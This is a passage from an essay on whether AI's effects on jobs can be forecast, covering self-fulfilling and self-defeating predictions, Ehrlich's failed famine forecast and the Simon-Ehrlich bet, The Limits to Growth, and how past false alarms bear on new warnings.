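People can also respond to a forecast before there is any policy. A self-defeating prophecy causes events that make it false. McDonough notes that Marx gave capitalists a kind of handbook for preventing the revolution he predicted, since they could read about the faults of capitalism and correct them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite, a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief causes the events that make it true. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can make depositors withdraw their money until the bank fails. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies Merton's idea to AI and criticises many scenarios of AI catastrophe for leaving out how people will interpret the technology and respond to it.

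Some economists concluded that accurate public forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions would always move the outcome away from the forecast. Oskar Morgenstern argued for this conclusion in 1928, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) refuted the premise about people's reactions in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did the economist Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls the same year.

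If *p* is the published forecast and *f*(*p*) is the outcome after people have reacted to it, the forecast is correct when *p* = *f*(*p*). Suppose forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 100, and *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. The gap *f*(*p*) − *p* must therefore equal zero for at least one forecast from 0 to 100, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers several variables at once.

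For example, suppose that AI would displace 60% of the workers in an occupation if everyone expected no displacement. Each percentage point in the published forecast leads some workers to retrain and some employers to change their plans, and this lowers the outcome by half a point:

*f*(*p*) = 60 − 0.5*p*

If the forecaster announces that 60% will lose their jobs, people react strongly and only 30% do. If the forecaster announces 20%, people react too little and 50% do. The correct forecast is 40%, the solution to *p* = 60 − 0.5*p*, because the reactions to that announcement reduce displacement to exactly 40%.

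To find that number, the forecaster has to know *f*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this requires knowing both how the economy works and how far people will believe the forecast. If people react only half as strongly as expected, the formula becomes 60 − 0.25*p*. An announcement of 40% then leads to 50% displacement, and the correct forecast would have been 48%. The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster may be unable to find it.

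With enough repetitions, the forecaster could find a forecast that matches the outcome by trial and error. In the first version of the example, forecasting 60% gives 30%, forecasting 30% gives 45%, and forecasting 45% gives 37.5%. If the forecaster keeps announcing the last result, the results approach 40%. Perdomo proves more generally that forecasters who don't know *f* can produce calibrated forecasts, however people react, by publishing forecasts, observing the outcomes and adjusting. But halving the error takes about four times as many trials. Schools that predict which pupils will struggle get new trials every year, whereas AI will transform the economy at most once, so economists won't be able to repeat the transition with a different forecast.

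The response to a forecast can also be discontinuous. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a stylised example from the Covid pandemic. If forecasters put the chance of a surge in cases above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there is no surge. If they put it at 50% or lower, the government does nothing and cases surge, so every possible forecast is wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

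Perdomo's method handles such jumps by having the forecaster choose at random between forecasts. These forecasts are calibrated but can be useless. In one of his examples, a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing. A forecaster who announced 0% would score 0.01, because the announcement itself would make the event very unlikely.

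The most accurate forecast is not necessarily the best one to publish. In the displacement example, 40% of workers lose their jobs if officials publish the correct forecast, but only 30% do if they publish a false forecast of 60%. Officials might be tempted to exaggerate, though people would presumably stop believing them eventually. An outcome milder than the forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster misunderstood the situation, since the warning may have prevented the harm.

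### Conditional forecasts as a way out

Boeken and colleagues show that conditional forecasts can solve the problem in the Covid example. The forecaster says that cases will surge without distancing and will not surge with it. Both statements are true whatever the government decides, because the forecast affects cases only through that decision.

This is also the kind of forecast that steering needs, but it is hard to make. Suppose economists forecast employment with and without a subsidy for certain AI tools. If the forecast influences the government's decision, it is no less accurate, because it covers both outcomes. But students may also respond to it by choosing different careers, or investors by backing different companies. The economists would then have to make the forecast conditional on these reactions as well. Forecasting over a short period avoids some of the difficulty. Some Covid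 forecasters looked only a short way ahead, so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring rules, including the Brier score, can stop rewarding honesty when forecasts influence decisions. Suppose policy A has a 30% chance of causing mass unemployment and policy B is certain to cause it. The government will choose whichever policy the forecaster rates as safer. An honest forecaster says 30% and 100%, the government chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A dishonest forecaster could say 100% for A and 99% for B. The government then chooses B, mass unemployment follows, and the forecaster gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0001. Nobody can check the lie about A because the government never tried it. One remedy Boeken and colleagues propose is to tie the forecaster's score to how well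 the decision turns out. That requires people to agree on what counts as a good outcome, and in disputes about AI and work they often don't.

### Different philosophies of technological history

None of these arguments rules out all foresight about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement among experts has more to do with beliefs about history than with the technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists regard the change as inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak sceptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but use different models, and strong sceptics reject such forecasts altogether.

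The critics' second premise is a form of strong scepticism. Fisher and Severini also classify Acemoglu as a strong sceptic, because he limited his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years and doubted longer forecasts. Acemoglu, the best-known advocate of steering, therefore shares much of his opponents' pessimism about foresight, and disagrees with them mainly about what governments should do without it.

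Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions. The first is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people would recognise it. The second is how far back and how far ahead a forecaster should look. The third is whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. They think none of these questions can be answered with scientific proof.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, while the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. Their long disagreement is hard to resolve because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks much like an exponential. Under the standard S-curve, a quantity *y* with a ceiling *L* grows at the proportional rate *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *k* is its growth rate far below the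 ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, it grows only 5% more slowly than a true exponential, and at 0.5% of the ceiling, only 0.5% more slowly. Unless the measurements are very precise, a forecaster cannot tell whether the technology has room to grow twentyfold or two-hundredfold. Kurzweil also argues that when one technology levels off, another takes over, so even a clear slowdown in one technology would not settle the disagreement.

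Extrapolating growth and fitting S-curves have both produced errors. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption data and expected use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

These errors also suggest that Fisher and Severini overstate how hard it is to answer the questions with evidence. A forecast of 72% is precise enough to be proved wrong, and people can learn from the error. The first question also matters less for jobs than for philosophy, since an employer can replace a clerk with software whether or not the software is truly intelligent. Economists also have some evidence on the third question. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about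 every thirteen years, so the number of researchers would have to double in that time to keep progress steady. That supports the sceptics if people continue to do the research. If AI does most of it, research effort could grow much faster, and the past rate of progress would be a poor guide.

Belief in one of these philosophies can affect the outcome. Moore said that his law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to work similarly, since optimistic ones attract money and talent that may speed up development. Palacio-Vera's model helps explain when this happens. If people do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run, a forecast can come true because it is widely believed. If they do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a road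 where they expect traffic, belief in the forecast tends to make it wrong. AI companies in a race resemble the depositors, while students who avoid occupations they expect AI to take over may resemble the drivers.

For this reason, Fisher and Severini warn that advanced AI may become inevitable largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. They want governments and companies to recognise how uncertain this belief is, and so to see that they can still influence the technology.

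## Ehrlich's famines and other failed predictions of catastrophe

The population bomb, to which John Cochrane compared fears about AI, was one of the most famous failed forecasts of the twentieth century. It came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who helped found the study of co-evolution, in which species such as caterpillars and their host plants shape one another. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) reports that he died in March 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* recounts that he wrote *The Population Bomb* quickly, and that the cheap paperback sold millions of copies and made him famous.

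### Predictions and scenarios in *The Population Bomb*

Ehrlich (1968) opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He admitted that the exact scale of the famines was hard to guess, but he had no doubt that they would come, and he used them to argue for population control, by compulsion if voluntary methods failed.

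The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich labelled "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, a war in Thailand ends with Chinese nuclear explosions off the American west coast, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, a nuclear war in the 1980s wipes out humanity, and cockroaches are the most intelligent survivors. In the third, which is meant to be cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, the pope gives his blessing to abortion, and perhaps half a billion people starve before an international recovery plan starts in 1985.

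Critics often count these stories as failed predictions, and Ehrlich objected to this in an interview with Retro Report. He had a point, since he had written that none of them would come true as stated. But he had also written that they showed the kinds of disaster that would occur, and he challenged readers to think of a more optimistic scenario than the third, in which half a billion people die. That amounts to a forecast, because it implies that he considered a death toll of that size to be at the mild end of the believable outcomes.

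Some of Ehrlich's later predictions were stranger. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) quotes him as saying that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money implies a 50% probability, which earns a Brier score of 0.25, while a forecast of certain famine scores 1, the worst possible, if there is no famine. The England prediction scores better even though it was more absurd, so we can learn little from scoring a single forecast.

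### Famine deaths and Indian harvests

The World Peace Foundation, a research institute that studies famine, has estimated the deaths in every famine since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. For the 1970s, its *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) lists 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh, 1.21 million in Cambodia, 230,000 in China's Henan province and 103,000 in East Timor. An older version, *Historic Famines* (2024), adds 101,000 in the Sahel between 1969 and 1974. The total is about 3.1 million, not counting a famine in Ethiopia. If "hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast was too high by a factor of about sixty.

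Famine had become much less deadly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts the toll at about 130 million from 1870 to 1970 and at fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022, although new famines broke out nearly as often as before and deaths have risen again in the past few years. These figures are rough. The foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes a remarkable lack of research on famine deaths between the 1960s and the 1990s, especially in Africa. But Ehrlich could have been right about the 1970s only if researchers had missed about 98% of the deaths.

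The famines that did happen also had different causes from the one Ehrlich described, which was food production falling behind population. In Cambodia, people starved because of the Khmer Rouge's policies. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) summarises research finding that food per person in Bangladesh did not drop significantly in 1974. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. Over the longer run, food per person rose in every region as populations grew.

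India was Ehrlich's main example. He quoted Raymond Ewell, an American specialist who did not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980, and the forecaster Louis Bean, who thought the 1967–68 harvest of 93 to 95 million tons was about the maximum. Bean put the odds at two to one that output would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. According to India's agriculture ministry, farmers harvested 94 million tonnes in 1968–69, 99.5 million in 1969–70 and 108 million in 1970–71. By 1980–81 the harvest was about 130 million.

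A severe drought hit the state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, and researchers still disagree about whether it raised the death rate. India's harvests grew only slightly faster than its population in the 1970s, so the country did not become well fed. But it avoided mass famine because its harvests kept up with population growth, which Ewell and Ehrlich had thought could not happen.

### How the forecast went wrong

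The reasoning about India can be set out in four steps:

1. The population will grow by about 200 million, or 40%, by 1980.
2. Feeding everyone even as poorly as before will therefore take about 40% more grain.
3. Farmers cannot raise output that much in the time available, and other countries cannot make up the difference.
4. Therefore, very large numbers of people will starve.

The first step was nearly right, since most of the people who would be alive in 1980 had already been born. The second step is simple arithmetic, but the third step was mistaken.

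Ehrlich considered the ways people hoped to raise food production, and he was right to reject several of them. Farming the deserts of Nevada would have needed far more desalinated water than anyone could supply, and much of the soil under the Amazon forest becomes infertile soon after farmers clear the trees. Nobody knew how to farm the open sea. The most promising approach, he said, was to plant new varieties of wheat and rice that could at least double yields under good conditions. Farmers had already planted an estimated 16 million acres with them in the 1967–68 season, and the agricultural economist Lester Brown thought this area might double in a year.

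Ehrlich gave some sensible reasons for caution. The new varieties needed irrigation and fertiliser, which many farmers could not get, and nobody knew how well they would resist pests over several years. He concluded that until they had proved themselves "we would be wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates". This is reasonable advice for a government deciding how much grain to store, but a cautious planning assumption is not an estimate of how likely famine is. If he thought the new varieties had even a one-in-three chance of succeeding, he should have given famine at most a two-in-three chance, but he told his readers it was certain.

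He also dismissed signs that birth rates were falling. People who took comfort in them, he wrote, were like someone who sees a slightly warmer day in late December and thinks spring is coming. World population growth peaked at about the time the book appeared. But this mistake had little to do with why his forecast for the 1970s failed. If growth had slowed overnight from 2% to 1.5% a year, there would have been only about 5% fewer people to feed after ten years and 22% fewer after fifty. Lower birth rates therefore mattered mainly for his longer-term outlook, and higher crop yields averted the famines he had forecast for the 1970s. Average yields worldwide have tripled in the last six decades, according to Our World in Data (2025).

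Ehrlich's failed forecast is a poor illustration of Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, because the decisive invention, the new seeds, already existed and he described it in his own book. Nobody could have known in 1968 how well the seeds would do, but a careful forecaster with the same information would have been much less confident. Most of Ehrlich's error therefore came from overconfidence, which forecasters can reduce.

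### The Ehrlichs' reply

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book without being named as an author, defended it in a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They conceded that they had underestimated the Green Revolution, the spread of new grain varieties together with fertiliser and irrigation. They called the book's scenarios a tactical error because critics treated them as predictions, and admitted that the timing in them was far off. But they argued that the book had been right about the basic danger, estimating that perhaps 300 million people had died of hunger and hunger-related diseases since 1968. They thought its most serious flaw was that it was much too optimistic, because the environmental damage from a growing population had turned out worse than they had realised.

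The figure of 300 million includes deaths from chronic hunger, whereas Ehrlich forecast hundreds of millions of deaths from famine. A famine is an acute crisis that raises the death rate above its usual level. Chronic hunger kills people every year, mostly by making them more vulnerable to disease, and was already doing so when Ehrlich wrote. He cited one estimate that 3.5 million people would starve in 1968 and another that malnutrition killed five million Indian children a year. At those rates, between 140 and 210 million people would have died by 2009 even if nothing had got worse. Ehrlich predicted a large increase on top of this within ten years, but the world's death rate fell during the 1970s.

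The total also depends heavily on which deaths are attributed to hunger. Our World in Data puts deaths from too little protein or too few calories at almost half a million a year in the 1990s, and at less than half that more recently. The Ehrlichs' figure comes to more than seven million a year. Their count is not necessarily wrong, since a malnourished child who dies of measles may be recorded as a measles death, but neither count supports the 1968 prediction.

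The claim that the book was too optimistic is a new forecast about different harms. Climate change may do enormous damage, and the book did mention that carbon dioxide warms the planet, though Ehrlich could not then say whether pollution would heat or cool it overall. But that damage would not make the famine forecast right, because the forecast had a date and a cause. No evidence could refute a prediction of catastrophe if forecasters could move it to a later decade and another cause whenever it failed.

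### The bet with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought that when a material became scarce and expensive, people would use less of it, look for new supplies, find substitutes and recycle, and eventually it would be cheaper than before. He offered to bet on this and let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a period of ten years from September 1980.

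The two sides started with an imaginary $200 worth of each metal. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich's side could therefore lose no more than $1,000, while Simon's losses had no limit. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight*. Tin and tungsten had lost more than 60% of their value. Nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly, and both would have been up if the bet had ended a year earlier.

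Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, used prices from the US Geological Survey to run the same bet over each of the 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich's side would have won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. It would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year periods. The decade from 1980 was one of the fifteen worst for Ehrlich, and the one from 1998 to 2008 was the best.

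*Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analysed the bet as an investment, using what each man could have known in 1980. It found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen basket of metals. This suggests that he lost partly through bad luck and partly through a poor choice of metals, neither of which has much to do with whether the world is running out of them.

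Human Progress, which defends Simon, compared the metals with the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers rather than consumer prices, extended the data to 2019, and found that Simon would have won 54.2% of the time. Measured this way, the basket became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019. But this is a different question, because wages rose mainly as workers became more productive in general, so an hour's pay could buy more copper even if copper had become somewhat harder to find. Leaving out years when the United States was at war, on the ground that the original contract cancelled the bet in that case, raises Simon's share to 69.9%. Since the excluded years include the War on Terror, this also removes much of the commodity boom that gave Ehrlich his best results.

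The 61.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten-year periods overlap. For example, 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with 1951 to 1961. The data therefore contain only about ten independent decades, and a fair coin gives at least six heads in ten tosses 38% of the time.

The bet's payout rule also favors whoever bets on rising prices. Suppose one metal doubles in price and another halves. Simon owes $200 on the first and collects $100 on the second, so Ehrlich wins, even though a doubling followed by a halving would leave a single metal's price unchanged. This may partly explain why Hannah Ritchie, who scored each metal separately for Our World in Data, found that the two men would each have won about half the time.

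Ritchie considers ten years too short to test either man's view, because wars, recessions and cartels can move prices a lot even when the amount of metal left in the ground hasn't changed. She finds that the prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly steady level for more than a century, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as in 1900. She takes this as support for Simon. This longer record is much better evidence than the bet, but it cannot rule out a later shortage, since prices may not rise until the shortage is close.

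The bet was good evidence against a confident prediction of scarcity within ten years, but it was weak evidence against milder concerns and had no bearing on whether people would starve. For example, Simon's view might have implied a 40% chance that the basket would become more expensive, and a moderate version of Ehrlich's a 60% chance. Simon's win would then have been 1.5 times as likely if he was right as if Ehrlich was, so someone who began by giving the two views equal odds should have ended up at 60% for Simon. If Ehrlich's view instead implied a 95% chance of higher prices, the same result should have moved that person to 92% for Simon.

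The two men never agreed on a rematch. Simon offered a larger bet, and in 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider made a counter-offer based mostly on environmental measures, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon turned it down because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Later evaluations of the counter-offer gave mixed results, according to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*. Simon would have won on nearly all of his own measures. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, according to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*.

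### *The Limits to Growth*

Critics often mention Ehrlich together with the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The Club, an informal international association of about seventy people, none of whom held public office, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows. The team built a computer model of five growing quantities: population, food production, industrialisation, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources. The first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, argues that nearly all human activities follow exponential curves.

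The most criticised part of the book is a table of minerals. For each one it gives three estimates of how many years the supply would last. The first assumes that people go on using the known reserves at the current rate, the second that use keeps growing, and the third that use keeps growing but reserves are five times as large. These are some of the figures, in years:

| Mineral | Known reserves, constant use | Known reserves, growing use | Five times the reserves, growing use |
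|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

If reserves would last *s* years at constant use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they last *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

For copper, *s* was 36 years and *r* was 4.6% a year, which gives a *t* of 21 years. Multiplying the reserves by five raises *s* to 180 years but *t* only to 48. The table was meant to show that when use grows exponentially, even a huge discovery delays depletion surprisingly little.

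The middle column shows how long each resource would last if use kept growing and nobody found any more. The column next to it drops the second condition. The figures for oil range from 20 to 50 years, and the book doesn't claim that either end is correct. Later critics added the middle column's figures to 1972 and mistook the results for forecasts. The journalist Ronald Bailey, for instance, wrote in 1989 that the book had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992.

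The table still has a weakness similar to Ehrlich's ceiling on harvests. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. The book put copper reserves at about 300 million tons. Miners have since extracted more than twice that, and the US Geological Survey now estimates that nearly a billion tonnes remain. Even the assumption of five times the reserves was too low for copper, though it must have looked generous in 1972.

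Meadows and colleagues did make one forecast about minerals that critics rarely quote. They wrote that if use kept growing as projected, most of the important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly 100 years from now", that is, in 2072. The flat prices that Ritchie found count against this forecast so far, but they do not settle it because almost half the period remains.

The book's main results are scenarios from the computer model. In the "standard run", in which people make no major changes, industrial output and food per person peak in the early twenty-first century and then collapse as resources run short. With twice the resources, the collapse comes from pollution instead. In other runs, policies to limit population and industrial growth lead to a stable world. The team warned that its graphs showed general tendencies, not exact predictions for particular years. But it also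 made a conditional forecast that, if growth continued unchanged, the most probable result would be a sudden decline within a hundred years.

Researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner's *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008) found that data from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run better than the runs with new technology or a stable population. Gaya Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) used later data and a revised version of the model, and found that two scenarios fitted best. One assumes doubled resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress that prevents collapse.

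These comparisons show that the model described several decades of growth reasonably well. They are much weaker evidence for the collapse, because nearly everything in the standard run is still growing in 2000. A forecaster who had extended the trends of 1970 would also have done well. Kurzweil and Modis had the same difficulty telling an exponential from the early part of an S-curve. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so the data that could distinguish them are only now coming in.

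## What past false alarms show about a new warning

Critics of steering seldom cite only Ehrlich. They list predicted famines, shortages and waves of unemployment that never came, and infer that the alarm about AI is probably false too. Roger Partridge, chairman of the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, argues this in a 2026 essay that Breaking Views republished. He focuses most on Jeremy Rifkin, who wrote in 1995 that automation would leave most of the world's workers jobless within a generation. Thirty years later, global unemployment is about 5%. Partridge also cites a 1964 memorandum in which 35 intellectuals told President Johnson that computerised automation would soon make work obsolete, and the labour economist Ewan Clague, who predicted in 1935 that machines would displace workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them.

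### The static mind and the working horse

Partridge thinks these forecasters made the same mistake of imagining the economy of their day with one part removed and nothing put in its place. His example is cash machines, which people in the early 1980s expected to eliminate bank tellers within a decade. The machines took over handing out cash, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more. In 2010 the United States had more tellers than in 1980. Teller numbers have fallen a good deal since then, as customers moved to online banking, so the example's support for his argument depends partly on the end year.

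The diagnosis fits Rifkin better than Ehrlich. Ehrlich was overconfident, but he had considered the new seeds. Partridge also makes the common mistake of reading the copper figure in *The Limits to Growth* as a forecast.

*Schumpeter Comes to Wellington*, Partridge's companion essay about cuts to New Zealand's public service, claims that alarms about lost jobs have been "wrong every time". One of his examples is the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. But he accepts that their distress was genuine and that the displaced trades never returned. So the Luddites were right about their own trades, and Partridge can call them wrong only because the country as a whole later grew rich.

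Partridge grants one exception, the working horse. Britain had more than a million working horses at the peak, and cars and tractors replaced nearly all of them. He dates the collapse between 1890 and 1930. That is too early, since British farmers still worked several hundred thousand horses in the late 1930s, but the collapse was eventually as complete as he says. The people who had worked with horses became mechanics, drivers and road builders.

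Partridge attributes the difference to horses' inability to retrain. But retraining helps only if the learner can do other work better or more cheaply than a machine. People wanted many new things in the 1920s, and horses were no use for most of them. Whether AI could put people in the same position depends on what it will be able to do, and we can't learn that from the history of earlier machines. Partridge expects carers, carpenters and chefs to stay in demand because their work needs a body or a hand, which amounts to a forecast that robots will lag behind language models.

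The comparison with horses can also be too pessimistic. Unlike horses, people own property and vote, so even those who could not find work might live on income from capital or tax-funded payments.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn a record like Partridge's into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

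(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that the trials are alike and that, before the first one, every frequency of success from 0 to 100% was equally likely. It works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 20 false alarms and no true ones, the next alarm has a 1 in 22 chance (about 4.5%) of being true.

A 4.5% chance that an alarm is real is high enough to justify many precautions. A government that responded to 22 alarms, 21 of them false, would still save money if each precaution worked and cost less than a twenty-second of the loss from the one real disaster. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that multiplying tiny chances by enormous disasters eventually leads to dubious conclusions, and that nobody has a good theory of where this begins. But 4.5% is not a tiny chance, and homeowners insure against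 fires that are much less likely.

The figure depends heavily on the reference class, the past cases used to set the base rate. SSRC's *The AI Apocalypse* cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 announced dates for the end of the world, most of them religious. If those are the relevant cases, the chance falls to about 0.5%. It is higher if the class is waves of new technology. Partridge describes three: the move out of farming between 1700 and 1850, the move out of manufacturing between 1950 and 2000, and the spread of computers after 1995. The economy absorbed the displaced workers each time, but three cases are too few to rule out much. If the only relevant case is the working horse, a species that met a more capable competitor for its work, the chance is two in three.

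| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted catastrophes | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Announced dates for the end of the world | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| New technologies that transformed work | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Species displaced by more capable ones | 1 | 1 | 67% |

These four estimates are for different events, and the end of the world is much worse than mass unemployment. In the smallest classes, the estimate also depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption. Some statisticians add half a success and half a failure instead, which lowers the 20% to 12.5% and the 4.5% to 2.4%. Anyone could also enlarge the last class by adding what happened to other species after modern humans spread. Neanderthals and other human species disappeared, while dogs and chickens became far more numerous.

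Choosing between the reference classes requires deciding whether AI will be a tool that people use or a competitor that can do whatever they do. The two sides mostly disagree about this, so the base rate cannot settle the argument. Even Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), a hostile history of such fears, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and that people should evaluate it apart from the general trend.

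In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Levy (2024) suggests a way to narrow the class of past warnings to compare with a new one. He partly accepts the critics' inference from past false alarms, because people enjoy stories about the end of the world and may believe them too easily. But he would also ask how many experts accepted a given warning, what evidence they had, and whether they acted as if they believed it. In a May 2012 poll, 8% of respondents around the world said the world would end that December, when the Mayan calendar reset, yet hardly anyone seems to have changed their plans. Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts. Climate scientists meet unusually high standards of evidence, and some have acted on their beliefs by deciding not to have children. Levy thinks it is too early to say which group the experts who warn about AI resemble.

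### What the record leaves out

Laplace's rule also needs a fair sample of past warnings, and lists of false alarms are not fair samples. Someone looking for twenty false alarms will find them whether false alarms make up nine-tenths of all warnings or one-tenth. Alexander makes this point about a popular argument that fears about AI are foolish because people once feared coffee. The coffee example shows only that at least one past worry was mistaken. Past warnings of human extinction are also an unfair sample, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

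Famous failed warnings are easier to remember than correct ones. According to Levy, almost no expert in the 1970s predicted an ice age, and most papers published that decade on how the climate would change correctly predicted warming. Yet critics often claim that scientists at the time predicted an ice age.

Other warnings were partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Palladium includes this fear among failed apocalypses, because the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population and civilisation survived, but it also credits those who foresaw the bombing of cities. The warning was accurate enough for an official deciding in 1932 whether London would need air-raid shelters.

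Some alarms look false because people acted on them. Before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the faults, and little went wrong on 1 January. Sceptics of the spending point out that Italy, Russia and other countries that did much less also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already corrected. Some of the faults that remained did harm. In Sheffield, about 150 pregnant women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome because of a date error. The repairs almost certainly prevented some failures, but nobody knows how much of the spending was necessary.

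Pollution is a clearer case. Palladium credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving it, but also reports that in the 1970s most wealthy countries required companies to clean up. Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are another example.

The chance that a new alarm is true depends heavily on how we count past alarms where people averted the harm. Suppose they did so in five of the twenty false alarms. If we leave those five out, Laplace's rule gives the next alarm a 1 in 17 chance (5.9%) of being true. If we count them as true, because the harm would have come without action, the chance is 6 in 22 (27%). The second figure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to act. But a warner can't claim a disaster that didn't happen as a success without evidence that the precautions worked. Ehrlich can't use this defence at all, since he wrote that no crash programme could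 prevent the famines.

False reassurances rarely appear in these lists. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Less than twenty-four hours later, as Alexander recounts, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Leaded petrol is a worse case, because people acted on the reassurance for decades and the lead poisoned children around the world. In 1924 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had developed the lead additive, washed his hands in it in front of reporters, although lead had already made him ill. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but recommended further study.

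Two examples don't show that reassurances are usually false, just as Ehrlich's failed warning doesn't show that warnings usually are. Alexander says he liked the Rutherford story as an argument about AI until he noticed it had the same form as the argument about coffee. To use either list as a rule of thumb, one would have to know whether needless panic is more common than neglected danger, and he doubts anyone has established this.

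Warnings can be informative even if most of them are false, so counting only the false alarms doesn't show how informative they are. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies will do serious harm, and people warn about 9 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 harmless ones. Four out of five warnings are then false. But a technology that people have warned about has a 20% chance of being harmful, compared with less than 2% for one that nobody has warned about.

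### The doctor and the drug

Partridge notes that AI had not visibly raised unemployment by the spring of 2026. Alexander's essay "Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument" (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024) explains why evidence of this kind can be weak. In its example, a patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against going higher, but the patient takes 250 mg and later 500 mg without harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that 500 mg would kill the patient, only that some dose might, so Alexander doesn't count the earlier warnings as failed predictions.

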